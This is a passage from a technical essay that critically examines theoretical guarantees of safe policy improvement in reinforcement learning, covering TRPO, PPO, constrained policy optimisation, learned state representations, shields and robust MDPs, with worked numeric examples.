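Instead of penalising KL divergence, TRPO maximises the surrogate subject to a KL limit $\delta_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is 0.01 in all of Schulman and colleagues' robot experiments. The inequality still holds for the resulting policy, but it no longer implies improvement. If the limit applied in every state, the penalty could reach $39{,}600\times0.01=396$. By the performance difference identity, no policy can lose more than 100 when advantages are at most 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, so the bound is vacuous. A cruder argument gives a tighter bound. A KL divergence of 0.01 allows a total variation distance of at most 0.071, so the expected advantage is at least −0.14 in every state and the loss is at most about 14.

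TRPO limits the average KL over the states that the old policy visits, rather than the largest KL, because a separate limit for every state is impractical. The original theorem then no longer applies. Suppose the robot's new policy crosses the bridge 0.9% of the time and always idles in the far district. The old policy never goes to that district, so the average excludes it and is only 0.009. The surrogate predicts a gain of 0.72, but the new policy loses 0.83.

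Schulman and colleagues compared a limit on the largest KL divergence with a limit on the average KL divergence. They did so only on the task of balancing a pole on a cart, with a six-parameter policy, because the largest KL was intractable elsewhere. The version that limited the largest KL learned somewhat more slowly, and they concluded that limiting the average has a similar effect.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, later proved a bound for average distances:

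$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim d^\pi}\left[\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi'}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big]-\frac{2\gamma\epsilon'}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{TV}}(s)\right],$$

where $D_{\mathrm{TV}}(s)$ is the total variation distance in state $s$ and $\epsilon'$ is the largest absolute value of the new policy's expected advantage in any state. The penalty now grows with the distance itself instead of its square. In the robot example, the bound allows a loss of 2.5, which covers the true loss. For a TRPO update, it gives a worst-case loss of

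$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta_{\mathrm{KL}}}\;\gamma\,\epsilon'}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

or about $1{,}400\,\epsilon'$ with a limit of 0.01 and $\gamma=0.99$. Achiam and colleagues present this result as tightening the connection between theory and practice. But the performance difference identity alone limits the loss to $100\,\epsilon'$. The new bound improves on that only if the KL limit is below about 0.00005, which is 200 times smaller than TRPO's.

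**Estimation error.** The theorem assumes exact advantages, though Schulman and colleagues note that Kakade and Langford's treatment of estimation error would carry over. With estimated advantages, the inequality needs an extra error term. If the estimated average advantage is off by 0.01, the surrogate is off by 1 at $\gamma=0.99$, four times the largest gain the theorem could certify in the example above.

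TRPO chooses a direction using a linear approximation of the surrogate and a quadratic approximation of the KL, then shortens the step until the surrogate improves and the KL limit holds. Approximate optimisation alone doesn't break the guarantee, because the theorem only requires a policy with a higher lower bound than the old policy, not the best possible one. But TRPO's check doesn't establish that the bound is higher, because it uses sampled estimates and leaves out the penalty. The check is still useful, since without it Schulman and colleagues occasionally saw a large step cause a "catastrophic degradation of performance".

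**From a KL limit to clipping.** PPO has no explicit limit. With $\rho$ as the importance ratio and a typical clipping range of 0.2, it maximises the average over the data of

$$\min\big(\rho\,A^\pi(s,a),\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A^\pi(s,a)\big).$$

Once the probability of a good action has risen by 20%, PPO's clipped objective gives that sample zero gradient. But nothing pulls the ratio back if it goes further, and updates for other samples can push it there because the network shares its weights. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) addresses the resulting "unbounded KL divergence problem" with a penalty that applies outside the trust region, though its analysis of monotonic improvement again uses the largest KL over states. PPO's clipping doesn't bound the change in policy, so the inequality doesn't guarantee improvement. Strictly enforcing the range wouldn't help much,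 because with every ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, the total variation distance could still reach 0.1, and the penalty would again be 396.

The same substitution appears in work on language models. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the trust-region bound, which uses the largest KL over all prompts, and then limits the average over a batch instead "for tractability". The robot's difficulty may not arise here. If a whole answer counts as one action, the policy doesn't affect which prompts arrive, so the occupancy stays fixed and the exact surrogate equals the true return without any penalty. A trust region would still protect against errors in the estimated advantages.

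### Gradients and surrogates in practice

The theory assumes that an update that raises the surrogate enough will also raise the true return. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) tested this on simulated walking and hopping robots in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*. Standard implementations estimate each gradient from about 2,000 state-action pairs. On the hardest task, a humanoid robot, the researchers compared such estimates with a reference gradient computed from ten million pairs. The directions agreed poorly, and agreement worsened as training went on. Across their experiments, the correlation was sometimes zero or even negative.

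The learned values were also inaccurate. On unseen data from a two-legged walker, the value network's predictions closely matched its training targets but were off from the true values by about 50%. The network still helped, since agents trained without one earned just over a tenth of the reward.

Ilyas and colleagues then moved the policy along the update direction and compared the surrogate with the true return. Early in training the two rose together, but later, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the return. With several orders of magnitude more data per update, TRPO's surrogate matched the return much better. On the humanoid task, however, moving along PPO's update direction still lowered the return, so sampling error can't fully explain the mismatch in that case.

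The agents nevertheless improved during training. An algorithm can make progress over hundreds of updates even if many of them make the policy worse. That is enough for someone who trains in a simulator and keeps the best policy, but not for someone who needs each deployed policy to be at least as good as the last.

### Where PPO's gains come from

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020), by many of the same researchers, lists nine features of the standard PPO code that the PPO paper mentions barely or not at all. They include rescaling the rewards, initialising the network in a particular way and lowering the learning rate during training. Each entry in the table is the average final reward of at least 80 agents.

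| Algorithm | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without the extra features | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with similar features | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO with the features | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO with similar features, no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Without the features, PPO and TRPO differ by at most 99 points. Adding them to TRPO raises its reward by 259 to 444 points, which supports Engstrom and colleagues' claim that these features account for most of PPO's advantage. But they go too far when they write that the choice of algorithm has no significant effect once the features are fixed. With the features, TRPO is 224 points ahead on the humanoid and PPO is 242 points ahead on the walker, and the confidence intervals don't overlap in either case. The comparison also favours TRPO a little, because Engstrom and colleagues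 searched for its best combination of features and added a schedule for its KL limit, while PPO used the standard set. Removing the clipping reduced the reward by 13% on the walker and made little difference on the humanoid.

They also measured the trust regions on the humanoid. TRPO kept the average KL within its limit, as its design requires. Well-tuned PPO also kept it low, with and without the extra features. But in both versions of PPO, the largest importance ratio consistently exceeded the limit that clipping was supposed to impose. Every ratio starts at 1, so clipping doesn't affect the first gradient step after collecting data. How far the policy moves therefore depends heavily on the learning rate and other optimiser settings.

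*Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (2020) repeated the comparison with separate implementations, and TRPO consistently beat PPO, with and without the extra features. This matches Engstrom and colleagues' humanoid result but not their walker result. Neither set of final rewards shows how often an update lowered the return, which is what a guarantee of monotonic improvement concerns.

### When exact updates need no penalty

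Kuba and others (2022) proved monotonic improvement for a version of PPO, but only with exact updates. The proof is part of a general framework called mirror learning. In each state, the new policy maximises the expected value of its actions, as measured by the old policy's action-value function, minus a "drift" that is never negative and equals zero if the policy stays the same. PPO's clipped objective has this form, with the drift equal to the amount that clipping removes from the surrogate.

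The proof is short in the tabular case. Keeping the old policy in a state gives a score of $V^\pi(s)$, so the best choice scores at least that much. Since the drift can't be negative, the new policy's expected advantage is at least zero in every state. Every term in the performance difference identity is then nonnegative whatever the new occupancy is, so the constant $C$ isn't needed. Schulman and colleagues point out that updates like these always improve the policy, but that estimation and approximation errors typically make the expected advantage negative in some states.

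The proof requires exact action values and a policy that can change in each state independently. Suppose instead that the robot's policy has a single weight, which sets both the probability of crossing at the depot and the probability of idling in the far district. This gives the same policies as the mixture above. A tabular policy could learn to cross and keep serving, for a return of 18, but the single-weight policy can't get a return above 13.4, and raising the weight beyond 0.14 lowers its return. Mirror learning shows that clipping is compatible with improvement, but its theorem doesn't cover a network trained on 2,000 samples. Delgrange and colleagues also use clipping in their deep algorithm, along with a learned state representation.

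### Guaranteed steps for parametric policies

Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019), in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, prove improvement directly for policies with shared parameters $\theta$. They require three constants that limit how sharply the log-probabilities of actions respond to the parameters. In every state, and on average over actions, the gradient of the log-probability has a length of at most $\psi$ and a squared length of at most $\kappa$, and its second derivative has a norm of at most $\xi$. With rewards of at most $R$ in absolute value, the curvature of the return is then at most

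$$\Lambda=\frac{R\,(\kappa+\xi)}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{2\gamma R\,\psi^2}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

A function with limited curvature can't turn downwards immediately, so a short enough step along the gradient must raise it. A step size of $1/\Lambda$ gives the largest guaranteed improvement, raising the return by at least $\|\nabla J\|^2/(2\Lambda)$. The result holds for continuous states and needs neither coverage nor a learned value function.

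The steps that guarantee improvement can be very small. For a policy that chooses between two actions and has a single parameter, the log-odds, the constants are $\psi=1/2$ and $\kappa=\xi=1/4$. With $R=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, $\Lambda$ is 500,000. If the gradient is 10, one step changes the log-odds by 0.00002 and guarantees a gain of 0.0001. At that rate, a guaranteed gain of 1 takes 10,000 updates, where returns range from −100 to 100.

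That calculation assumes an exact gradient. With estimates, the theorem guarantees improvement only if the estimated gradient is longer than its error bound. Papini and colleagues derive this bound from Chebyshev's inequality, and it requires many trajectories for high confidence. If a gradient estimate from one trajectory has a standard deviation of 100, and the estimated gradient has length 10, an update with a 5% chance of failure needs more than 2,000 trajectories. A 5% chance per update would allow an average of 500 failures over 10,000 updates. Keeping the total chance of any failure at 5% would take more than 20 million trajectories for each update.

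Papini and colleagues show that commonly used Gaussian and softmax policies meet the condition. For a network with several layers, the constants also depend on the weights, because larger weights in later layers amplify changes in earlier ones. If the weights can grow without limit, no finite $\Lambda$ exists.

### Adding a limit on cost

Return is often a poor measure of safety, so Achiam and colleagues also work with constrained MDPs, in which each step has a cost as well as a reward. The policy must keep its expected discounted cost $J_C$ at or below a limit $d$. Their bound on the difference between two policies applies equally to costs and rewards. Subtracting a penalty from the surrogate return and adding one to the surrogate cost gives an update that provably never lowers the return or breaks the limit, provided that the initial policy satisfies the limit.

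They expected the steps of that update to be too small, and replaced the penalties with a limit on the average KL, as in TRPO. The result is constrained policy optimisation (CPO). Its guarantee is

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}})\ \le\ d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta_{\mathrm{KL}}}\;\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the counterpart of $\epsilon'$ for costs. With a KL limit of 0.01 and $\gamma=0.99$, the cost may exceed its limit by $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$. If an unsafe state costs 1 per step, no policy can have a total cost above 100, so the guarantee is vacuous once $\epsilon_C$ reaches about 0.07. The theorem also assumes an exact solution with exact expectations.

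The program approximates both and has two safeguards. If an update has already broken the limit and the approximate problem has no solution, the next update ignores the reward and only reduces the cost. The program can also add a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon to the real cost, and constrain this higher total.

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated agents that had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. Averaged over five or ten runs, CPO kept the constrained cost close to its limit, while an alternative that gradually learned a penalty weight for the cost sometimes exceeded the limit during training. A fixed penalty weight was hard to choose. For a four-legged robot, a weight of 1 led to very high costs, and a weight of 5 produced a policy that earned no reward. Without the extra safety margin,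 CPO still came close to meeting the true limit. These averages don't show how often individual runs broke the limit.

CPO's results did not carry over well to a broader set of tasks. In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym, a collection of simulated navigation tasks with hazards, and compared CPO with versions of TRPO and PPO that learn a penalty weight for the cost. On nearly all of the tasks, CPO exceeded the cost limit, which they attributed to approximation errors. The simpler methods, which have no guarantee for intermediate policies, enforced the limit more reliably.

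## Safe improvement through a learned state representation

The bounds in the previous section limit how far a policy's action probabilities move, but an update to a deep network also changes how the network represents states. Its early layers form an encoder $\phi$, which turns a camera image into a short list of numbers called the latent state, and the later layers compute the action probabilities from the latent state alone. If the encoder gave every image of the depot one latent state and every image of the far district another, the delivery robot's policy would again be a table with two rows.

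Several methods try to recover guarantees this way. They learn an encoder together with a world model, which is a small MDP over latent states with transitions $\bar P$ and rewards $\bar R$. They then bound the gap between a policy's return in the world model and its return in the real environment.

### When two states count as the same

Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to each group of bisimilar states. *DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the video game Asteroids, where the colours of the asteroids vary at random without affecting play. Bisimilar states have the same optimal values, so an encoder can merge them without losing anything.

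Exact bisimilarity is too strict for learning, because a difference of 0.001 in one reward makes two states count as unrelated. The bisimulation distance is a graded version. It is the one function $d$ that satisfies

$$d(s_1,s_2)=\max_a\Big[(1-\gamma)\,|R(s_1,a)-R(s_2,a)|+\gamma\,W_d\big(P(\cdot\mid s_1,a),P(\cdot\mid s_2,a)\big)\Big].$$

Here $W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The right-hand side is a contraction, so applying it repeatedly converges to $d$, just as applying the Bellman operator repeatedly converges to the values. The optimal values of two states differ by at most $d/(1-\gamma)$.

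Suppose the robot has two depots that it can never leave, and staying earns 1 per step in one and 0.9 in the other. Then $d=0.1\times0.1+0.9\,d$, so $d=0.1$. The values can differ by at most $0.1/0.1=1$, and they reach this bound, since they are 10 and 9.

### The DeepMDP bounds

Computing this distance for images is far too expensive, so Gelada and colleagues train the encoder and world model on two prediction errors instead. The reward loss $L_R$ is the gap between real and predicted rewards. The transition loss $L_P$ is the Wasserstein distance between the real and predicted distributions of the next latent state. If both are the largest errors over all states and actions, then for every policy that acts on latent states,

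$$\big|Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\bar Q^{\pi}(\phi(s),a)\big|\le\frac{L_R+\gamma K_V L_P}{1-\gamma},$$

provided that the policy's value in the model changes by at most $K_V$ per unit of latent distance. The proof follows the tabular one, with one fresh error per step and a discounted sum.

A finite $K_V$ requires smooth rewards and transitions. If $K_R$ and $K_P$ limit how much the policy's expected reward and its next-state distribution change per unit of latent distance, then $K_V=K_R/(1-\gamma K_P)$, provided that $K_P<1/\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.99$, one step may increase the distance between two latent states by at most about 1%. Gelada and colleagues call this assumption relatively strong.

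Nobody can measure the largest error over all possible images, so Gelada and colleagues prove the same bound for losses averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits in the long run. The conclusion then holds only on average over those states. If the robot's baseline never leaves the depot, an encoder can give the far district the depot's latent state without raising either loss. The bound remains true for the baseline but doesn't cover a policy that crosses the bridge.

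A constant encoder makes the transition loss zero everywhere, so only the reward loss discourages it. Gelada and colleagues found that training tends to reach this solution early and can take a while to leave it. In their simplest test, an agent ran around a circular track and saw only 32-by-32-pixel images. The encoder recovered the agent's two coordinates, and when the researchers added three identical tracks, it merged all four almost completely, as bisimulation requires.

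They then added the losses to an existing Atari agent and reported improvements on nearly all of 60 games, with three runs per game. In the experiments they treated transitions as deterministic to avoid computing Wasserstein distances. The agent used the losses only to shape its encoder and did not plan in the world model, so these scores are evidence for the representation but don't test the value bounds.

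### A merge that looks harmless

*Deep SPI*, by Delgrange and colleagues, addresses the case where the policy changes after the encoder has learned from the old policy's data. In their example, a starting state usually leads to state 2 and, with a small probability $\epsilon$, to state 3. The encoder maps states 2 and 3 to the same latent state. The current policy nearly always takes a safe action in both states, and their values under it are almost equal, so merging them seems reasonable. A second action, which the policy rarely takes, earns 2 in state 2 but loses $2/\epsilon$ in state 3.

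If $\epsilon=0.1$ and the policy tries the second action 1% of the time, then after 300 episodes the data have a 93% chance of containing at least one reward of 2 and a 74% chance of containing no loss of 20. An agent that switches to the second action can't tell the two states apart, so it takes that action in both and earns $0.9\times2-0.1\times20=-0.2$ on average before discounting.

Splitting the latent state would solve the problem, but nothing in the old data would lead the agent to do so. Delgrange and colleagues address this by limiting the importance ratio. If each update can multiply the action's probability by at most 1.01, raising it from 1% to 50% takes about 390 updates. The agent collects fresh data with each update, so it will very probably observe the loss of 20 while the action is still uncommon.

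### Theorem by theorem

Theorem 1 concerns the policy alone, without an encoder or a world model. For a constant $C$ between 1 and 2, it allows only new policies that satisfy

$$2-C\le\frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\le C\quad\text{for all } s \text{ and } a.$$

If each update picks the policy with the highest expected advantage within these limits, the values never fall, and they converge to the optimum. Delgrange and colleagues prove this by showing that the update is a case of mirror learning. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, exact advantages, an exact maximum, a starting policy that gives every action some probability, and data that cover every state. The policy must also be free to change in each state separately, but an encoder that merges states prevents this.

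Theorem 2 brings in the encoder and allows infinitely many states. Let $D$ be the largest importance ratio between the new policy and the current policy $\pi_b$, and let $E$ be the average gap between real and modelled values under the new policy, over the states that $\pi_b$ visits. The new policy takes each action at most $D$ times as often as $\pi_b$ does, so looking one step ahead gives

$$E\le D\,(L_R+\gamma K_V L_P)+\gamma D\,E.$$

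At each step, discounting multiplies the error by $\gamma$, and the change of policy can multiply it by $D$. If $\gamma D<1$, solving for $E$ gives a finite bound. Soft-SPIBB's failed assumption, $\kappa\gamma<1$, served the same purpose, but it was a claim about the environment, whereas the designer can choose $D$.

What matters for safety is the gap at the start of an episode, and $E$ is only an average. If episodes last $T$ steps on average, the start makes up a share $1/T$ of all steps, so the gap there can be as large as $T$ times the average. Theorem 2 therefore bounds the difference between real and modelled returns by

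$$T\cdot\frac{L_R/\gamma+K_V L_P}{1/D-\gamma}.$$

It requires episodes that end with probability one, $\gamma>1/2$, the smoothness constants from DeepMDP, and a ratio below $1/\gamma$.

Theorem 3 is the safe improvement result. It applies Theorem 2 to both the new and the current policy and chains the inequalities as in the tabular proof. The real improvement is at least the improvement in the world model minus

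$$\zeta=T\,\big(L_R/\gamma+K_V L_P\big)\left(\frac{1}{1/D-\gamma}+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

There are no visit counts, and the losses are averages over the current policy's data. In exchange, the encoder must stay fixed throughout the update.

Theorem 4 concerns merged states. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the states that the current policy visits, the new policy's values in two states differ by at most $K_V$ times their latent distance, plus a tolerance $\varepsilon$, where

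$$\delta=\frac{4\,(L_R+\gamma K_V L_P)}{\varepsilon\,(1/D-\gamma)}.$$

Gelada and colleagues' version holds with certainty, but it divides the losses by how often the policy visits each of the two states, which is usually zero in a continuous space. Theorem 4 avoids the division by allowing exceptions, which can include rare states such as state 3 in the example.

### What the margin comes to

At $\gamma=0.99$, the ratio must stay below $1/\gamma\approx1.0101$. Suppose it is 1.005, episodes last 1,000 steps, the reward loss is 0.001 and the transition loss is zero. Then

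$$\zeta\approx1000\times0.00101\times(199+100)\approx302.$$

With rewards between −1 and 1, returns lie between −100 and 100, so the returns of two policies can differ by at most 200, and the guarantee is vacuous. It would be vacuous even if the policy didn't change, because $\zeta$ would still be 202. At a ratio of 1.010, $\zeta$ rises to about 10,300.

Such small updates also cannot raise the return much. If every action's advantage is at most 1 in absolute value, ratios between 0.995 and 1.005 can raise the return by at most 0.5. Certifying any gain would require a reward loss below about 0.0000017.

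If the latent space is discrete, the smoothness constants follow automatically and $K_V$ is 200 here, so a transition loss counts about 200 times as much as an equal reward loss. Theorem 4 is also weak with the original losses. It allows exceptions 8% of the time for a tolerance of 10, and 80% of the time for a tolerance of 1.

These calculations assume the true losses are known. In their appendix, Delgrange and colleagues also prove a version for losses estimated from samples. This version requires a discrete latent space, and by the formula in its proof, estimating the margin to within 1 at 95% confidence takes about $5\times10^{16}$ transitions in this example.

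### From the theorems to the algorithm

The algorithm, DeepSPI, replaces the hard limit on ratios with PPO's clipped objective. It subtracts small multiples of the reward and transition errors from each advantage before clipping. In slides from April 2026, Delgrange and colleagues say they don't add these errors to PPO's objective as losses because training on them changes the encoder, which changes the policy's action probabilities and may push them outside the permitted range.

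Placing the losses inside the clipped objective doesn't fully prevent this. When a sample's ratio leaves the range, clipping replaces the ratio with a constant, but the error terms still depend on the encoder, so in the formula as written their gradients still change the encoder. Engstrom and colleagues also measured PPO ratios outside the clipping range in training without any model losses.

DeepSPI updates the encoder, world model and policy together, but Theorem 3 assumes a fixed encoder. Theorems 2 and 4 allow a new encoder, as long as the resulting policy stays within the ratio limit. The program enforces smoothness in the reward and transition networks, but $K_R$ and $K_P$ also depend on the policy. If the policy stays at the depot in one latent state and crosses the bridge in another 0.01 away, its expected reward changes by 1 over that distance, so $K_R$ is at least 100.

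The transition loss is also hard to measure when outcomes are random. Each record contains only one next state, so the algorithm measures the average distance between that state and the model's predictions. This average never understates the true loss, but minimizing it can favour the wrong model. Suppose an action leads to latent state A 75% of the time and to B otherwise, with A and B one unit apart. The correct model scores $0.75\times0.25+0.25\times0.75=0.375$, while a model that always predicts A scores 0.25. Even unlimited data can't bring the measured loss below 0.25.

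The appendix lists a discount factor of 0.99 and a clipping range of 0.1 for the Atari experiments. At that discount factor, Theorems 2 to 4 require ratios below 1.0101, but the objective leaves ratios of up to 1.1 unpenalised, a deviation from 1 about ten times as large. A ratio of 1.1 would satisfy the theorems only with a discount factor below 0.909. Individual updates may have stayed under 1.0101 by chance, but nothing in the set-up required it, and Delgrange and colleagues don't report the largest ratios.

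### The maze and the Atari games

Delgrange and colleagues set the clipping range to $1/\gamma-1$ in a small maze based on the merged-states example. The agent, which sees the maze as an image, enters the first corridor with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. At the end of either corridor, moving right is safe, but moving up brings a large reward in the first corridor and a much larger loss in the second.

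| Policy at the corridor's end | Return |
|---|---|
| Up in the first corridor, right in the second | 8.0 |
| Right in both | 4.8 |
| Up in both | −1.1 |

DeepSPI learned to tell the corridors apart and reached a median of about 8 over ten runs, while PPO merged them and reached a median of about 4.8. PPO missed an improvement, but it didn't settle on the harmful policy described in the example. PPO also kept its default clipping range and had no model losses. Running it with DeepSPI's narrower range would have separated the effects of these two differences.

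The larger test used the standard set of 57 Atari games, made random by repeating the previous action 30% of the time. Over eight runs per game, DeepSPI had better aggregate scores than both PPO and PPO with the DeepMDP losses added directly. According to an appendix figure, DeepSPI improved on PPO in 41 of 61 games, although the benchmark has only 57. That comparison uses the highest median score reached during training, so a later collapse wouldn't affect it. DeepSPI's transition loss was on average 0.14 lower than DeepMDP's (95% interval 0.06 to 0.22), while the reward losses didn't differ significantly.

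Theorem 3 is most relevant to a policy trained inside the world model, but DeepSPI trains on real experience. Delgrange and colleagues also built DreamSPI, a variant that trains its policy on imagined trajectories. It made progress on several games, but its aggregate median score was below those of the baselines.

### Verifying a finite copy

A learned world model can also help to check a policy after training. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) record the behaviour of a policy produced by any deep method and use it to train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. This produces an MDP with finitely many latent states and actions, and a distilled policy, which is a simpler copy of the original that acts in this MDP. Because the model is finite, existing verification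 software can compute, for example, the probability that the distilled policy reaches its goal without passing through a failure state.

Earlier approaches usually required someone to supply an abstract model. This approach learns the model, and the result transfers to the real system under conditions similar to DeepMDP's. The transition loss under the distilled policy must be small. The encoder must also preserve labels such as "goal" and "failure", because if one latent state contained both flooded and dry streets, a computed probability of flooding would be meaningless. A designer can ensure this by making the label part of the latent state, provided the labels are correct. The theory also assumes that rewards are bounded and that every policy settles into a single long-run pattern of state visits, as happens in tasks that restart after each episode.

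The discounted probability of reaching a failure state illustrates how small the loss must be. It lies between 0 and 1, so $K_V$ is at most 1 in a discrete latent space, and the labels determine the reward exactly. The average DeepMDP bound then limits the error to $\gamma L_P/(1-\gamma)$, or $99\,L_P$ at $\gamma=0.99$. Guaranteeing an average error of at most 0.01 therefore requires a transition loss of about 0.0001. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring a loss to that precision takes about 150 million independent transitions at 95% confidence. The guarantee covers only the distilled policy, not the original network.

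### Shields on abstract models

While the agent acts, a shield blocks any action that could lead to a rule violation according to an abstract model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) points out that the shield depends on the model and the rule but not on how the learning algorithm works internally. It therefore works equally well whether the agent learns with a table or a neural network.

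The guarantee carries over if the abstract model includes everything the real system can do. Suppose the robot must never enter a flooded street. If the model omits a real route into the flood, the shield may let the robot take it. Extra routes in the model only make the shield block more actions than necessary.

This condition may fail when the model is learned from data. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) proves that a shield is safe if the learned model is a true abstraction, and its learning algorithm finds one if the data contain a certain set of examples. But the shield restricts exploration, so those examples may never appear, even in the limit. The paper argues that the shield still eventually blocks every unsafe action, which provides safety in the limit but not during learning.

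Other methods account for the error in the learned model. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) builds an abstraction from data and proves that its guarantees hold for the unknown system. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes shields for robust MDPs, which have a set of possible transition probabilities. Its shield admits exactly the policies that satisfy the safety rule with the required probability under the worst transition probabilities in the set. If sampling produces a set that contains the true probabilities with high confidence, the guarantee holds for the real MDP with the same confidence.

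*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) computes a shield on a latent world model learned from images, and acknowledges that safety in the real environment depends on how faithful the model is. A small average loss is not enough to ensure safety. Suppose the robot takes a risky turn in one step out of a thousand, and the world model wrongly predicts a dry street each time. In a discrete latent space, this error adds at most 0.001 to the average transition loss, but the shield will allow the turn.

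## Robust dynamic programming with approximated values

In a robust MDP, each policy is evaluated by its worst case over an uncertainty set of models, but comparing every policy against every model would be impractical even in small problems. In 2005, Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui showed that dynamic programming can find the best worst-case policy one state at a time if the set is rectangular. Their method stores a table with a value for every state. Replacing that table with features or a network causes several problems, and each later theory solves some of them by adding an assumption.

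### Why the set has to be rectangular

A set is $(s,a)$-rectangular if it has a separate set $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ of next-state distributions for each state-action pair, and every combination of choices from these sets counts as a possible model. The worst case for one pair then doesn't restrict the worst case for another, so we can take the minimum inside each update. This gives the robust Bellman operator:

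$$(\mathcal T f)(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{P\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\mathbb E_{s'\sim P}\big[V_f(s')\big],\qquad V_f(s')=\max_{a'}f(s',a').$$

Suppose the delivery robot has to cross two bridges, with an island between them, to reach a far district worth 20. An attempt to cross a sound bridge always succeeds, while an attempt on a damaged one succeeds 20% of the time and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. The designer knows that at most one bridge is damaged. With $\gamma=0.9$, a sound bridge multiplies the value of the other side by 0.9, and a damaged one multiplies it by about 0.64. The worst-case value of the trip is therefore $20\times0.9\times0.643\approx11.6$, which is more than the 10 from staying at the depot.

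This set is not rectangular, because damage to one bridge rules out damage to the other. The operator takes the worst row for each bridge separately, which allows both to be damaged. The resulting value is $20\times0.643^2\approx8.3$, and the robot stays home. This value is a valid lower bound, but for a larger set than the designer intended.

Without rectangularity, evaluating even one fixed policy is NP-hard, including when there are finitely many states and the uncertainty set is defined by linear constraints. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof of this result, which goes back to Wiesemann and others (2013). A weaker condition, $s$-rectangularity, still permits dynamic programming. It lets the worst case link the actions within a state but not different states.

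The robust operator is a contraction for almost the same reason as the ordinary one. For two guesses $f$ and $g$, let $P_g$ be the worst distribution for $g$. The worst-case average of $V_f$ is at most its average under $P_g$, which exceeds the average of $V_g$ under $P_g$ by at most the largest gap between $f$ and $g$. The same bound holds with $f$ and $g$ swapped, so each update multiplies the largest gap by at most $\gamma$.

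*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021), by Wang and Zou, gives this proof for a simple set called $R$-contamination. The next state comes from the nominal model, the estimated or simulated model at the centre of the set, with probability $1-R$, and can be any state with probability $R$. If the worst state has value zero, the robust problem is an ordinary one with discount factor $\gamma(1-R)$. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $R=0.1$, that discount factor is 0.891, and the effective planning horizon falls from $1/(1-0.99)=100$ steps to $1/(1-0.891)\approx 9$.

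### One robust update with numbers

Suppose crossing a bridge has three possible outcomes, and the uncertainty set contains every distribution within an $\ell_1$ distance of 0.4 from the nominal one. This is a total variation distance of 0.2, so the worst case moves a probability of 0.2 from the best outcome to the worst.

| Outcome | Current value | Nominal probability | Worst-case probability |
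|---|---|---|---|
| Far district | 20 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Back at the depot | 10 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Stuck in the river | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The average value is 15 in the nominal model and 11 in the worst case. After discounting at 0.9, crossing is worth 13.5 in the nominal model and 9.9 in the worst case. Staying is worth 10, so the nominal update selects crossing and the robust update selects staying.

With a table, we can solve this minimisation by sorting the outcomes by value. *Scalable First-Order Methods for Robust MDPs* (2020) develops faster updates for sets with more complicated shapes, but still computes values without function approximation. A deep method usually has only sampled next states, not a list of outcomes and probabilities. It therefore uses the dual form, which replaces the search over distributions with a search over one number, $\eta$:

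$$\min_{P}\mathbb E_P[V]=\max_{\eta}\Big\{\mathbb E_{P_0}\big[\min(V(s'),\eta)\big]-\rho\,(\eta-V_{\min})\Big\}.$$

Here $P_0$ is the nominal distribution, $\rho$ is the total variation radius and $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value of any state. The number $\eta$ caps the values. A cap of 20 gives $15-0.2\times20=11$, the correct answer, while a cap of 10 gives $9-2=7$. The only expectation is under $P_0$, so nominal data are enough to estimate it. Apart from sampling error, a badly chosen cap can only make the result too low.

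Other sets have similar duals. The $\chi^2$ divergence adds up the squared changes in probability, each divided by the nominal probability. Mandal, Murthy and Srikant (2026), in *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning*, use

$$\min_{P}\mathbb E_P[V]=\max_\eta\Big\{\eta-\sqrt{1+\delta}\,\sqrt{\mathbb E_{P_0}\big[(\eta-V(s'))_+^2\big]}\Big\},$$

where $\delta$ is the radius and $(x)_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. With a radius of 0.25, the average value in the bridge example falls from 15 to 11.6.

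### Where approximation interferes

The robust operator shrinks the largest error over all states, but a least-squares fit controls an average error. As the two-state example in the first section showed, alternating the operator and the fit can diverge even without model uncertainty. Weighting the states by the evaluated policy's occupancy prevents this when there is no uncertainty. In the robust case, the relevant occupancy is the one under the worst-case model, which changes as the values change. *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* (2017) notes that it is unclear which weighting would make the combined step a contraction.

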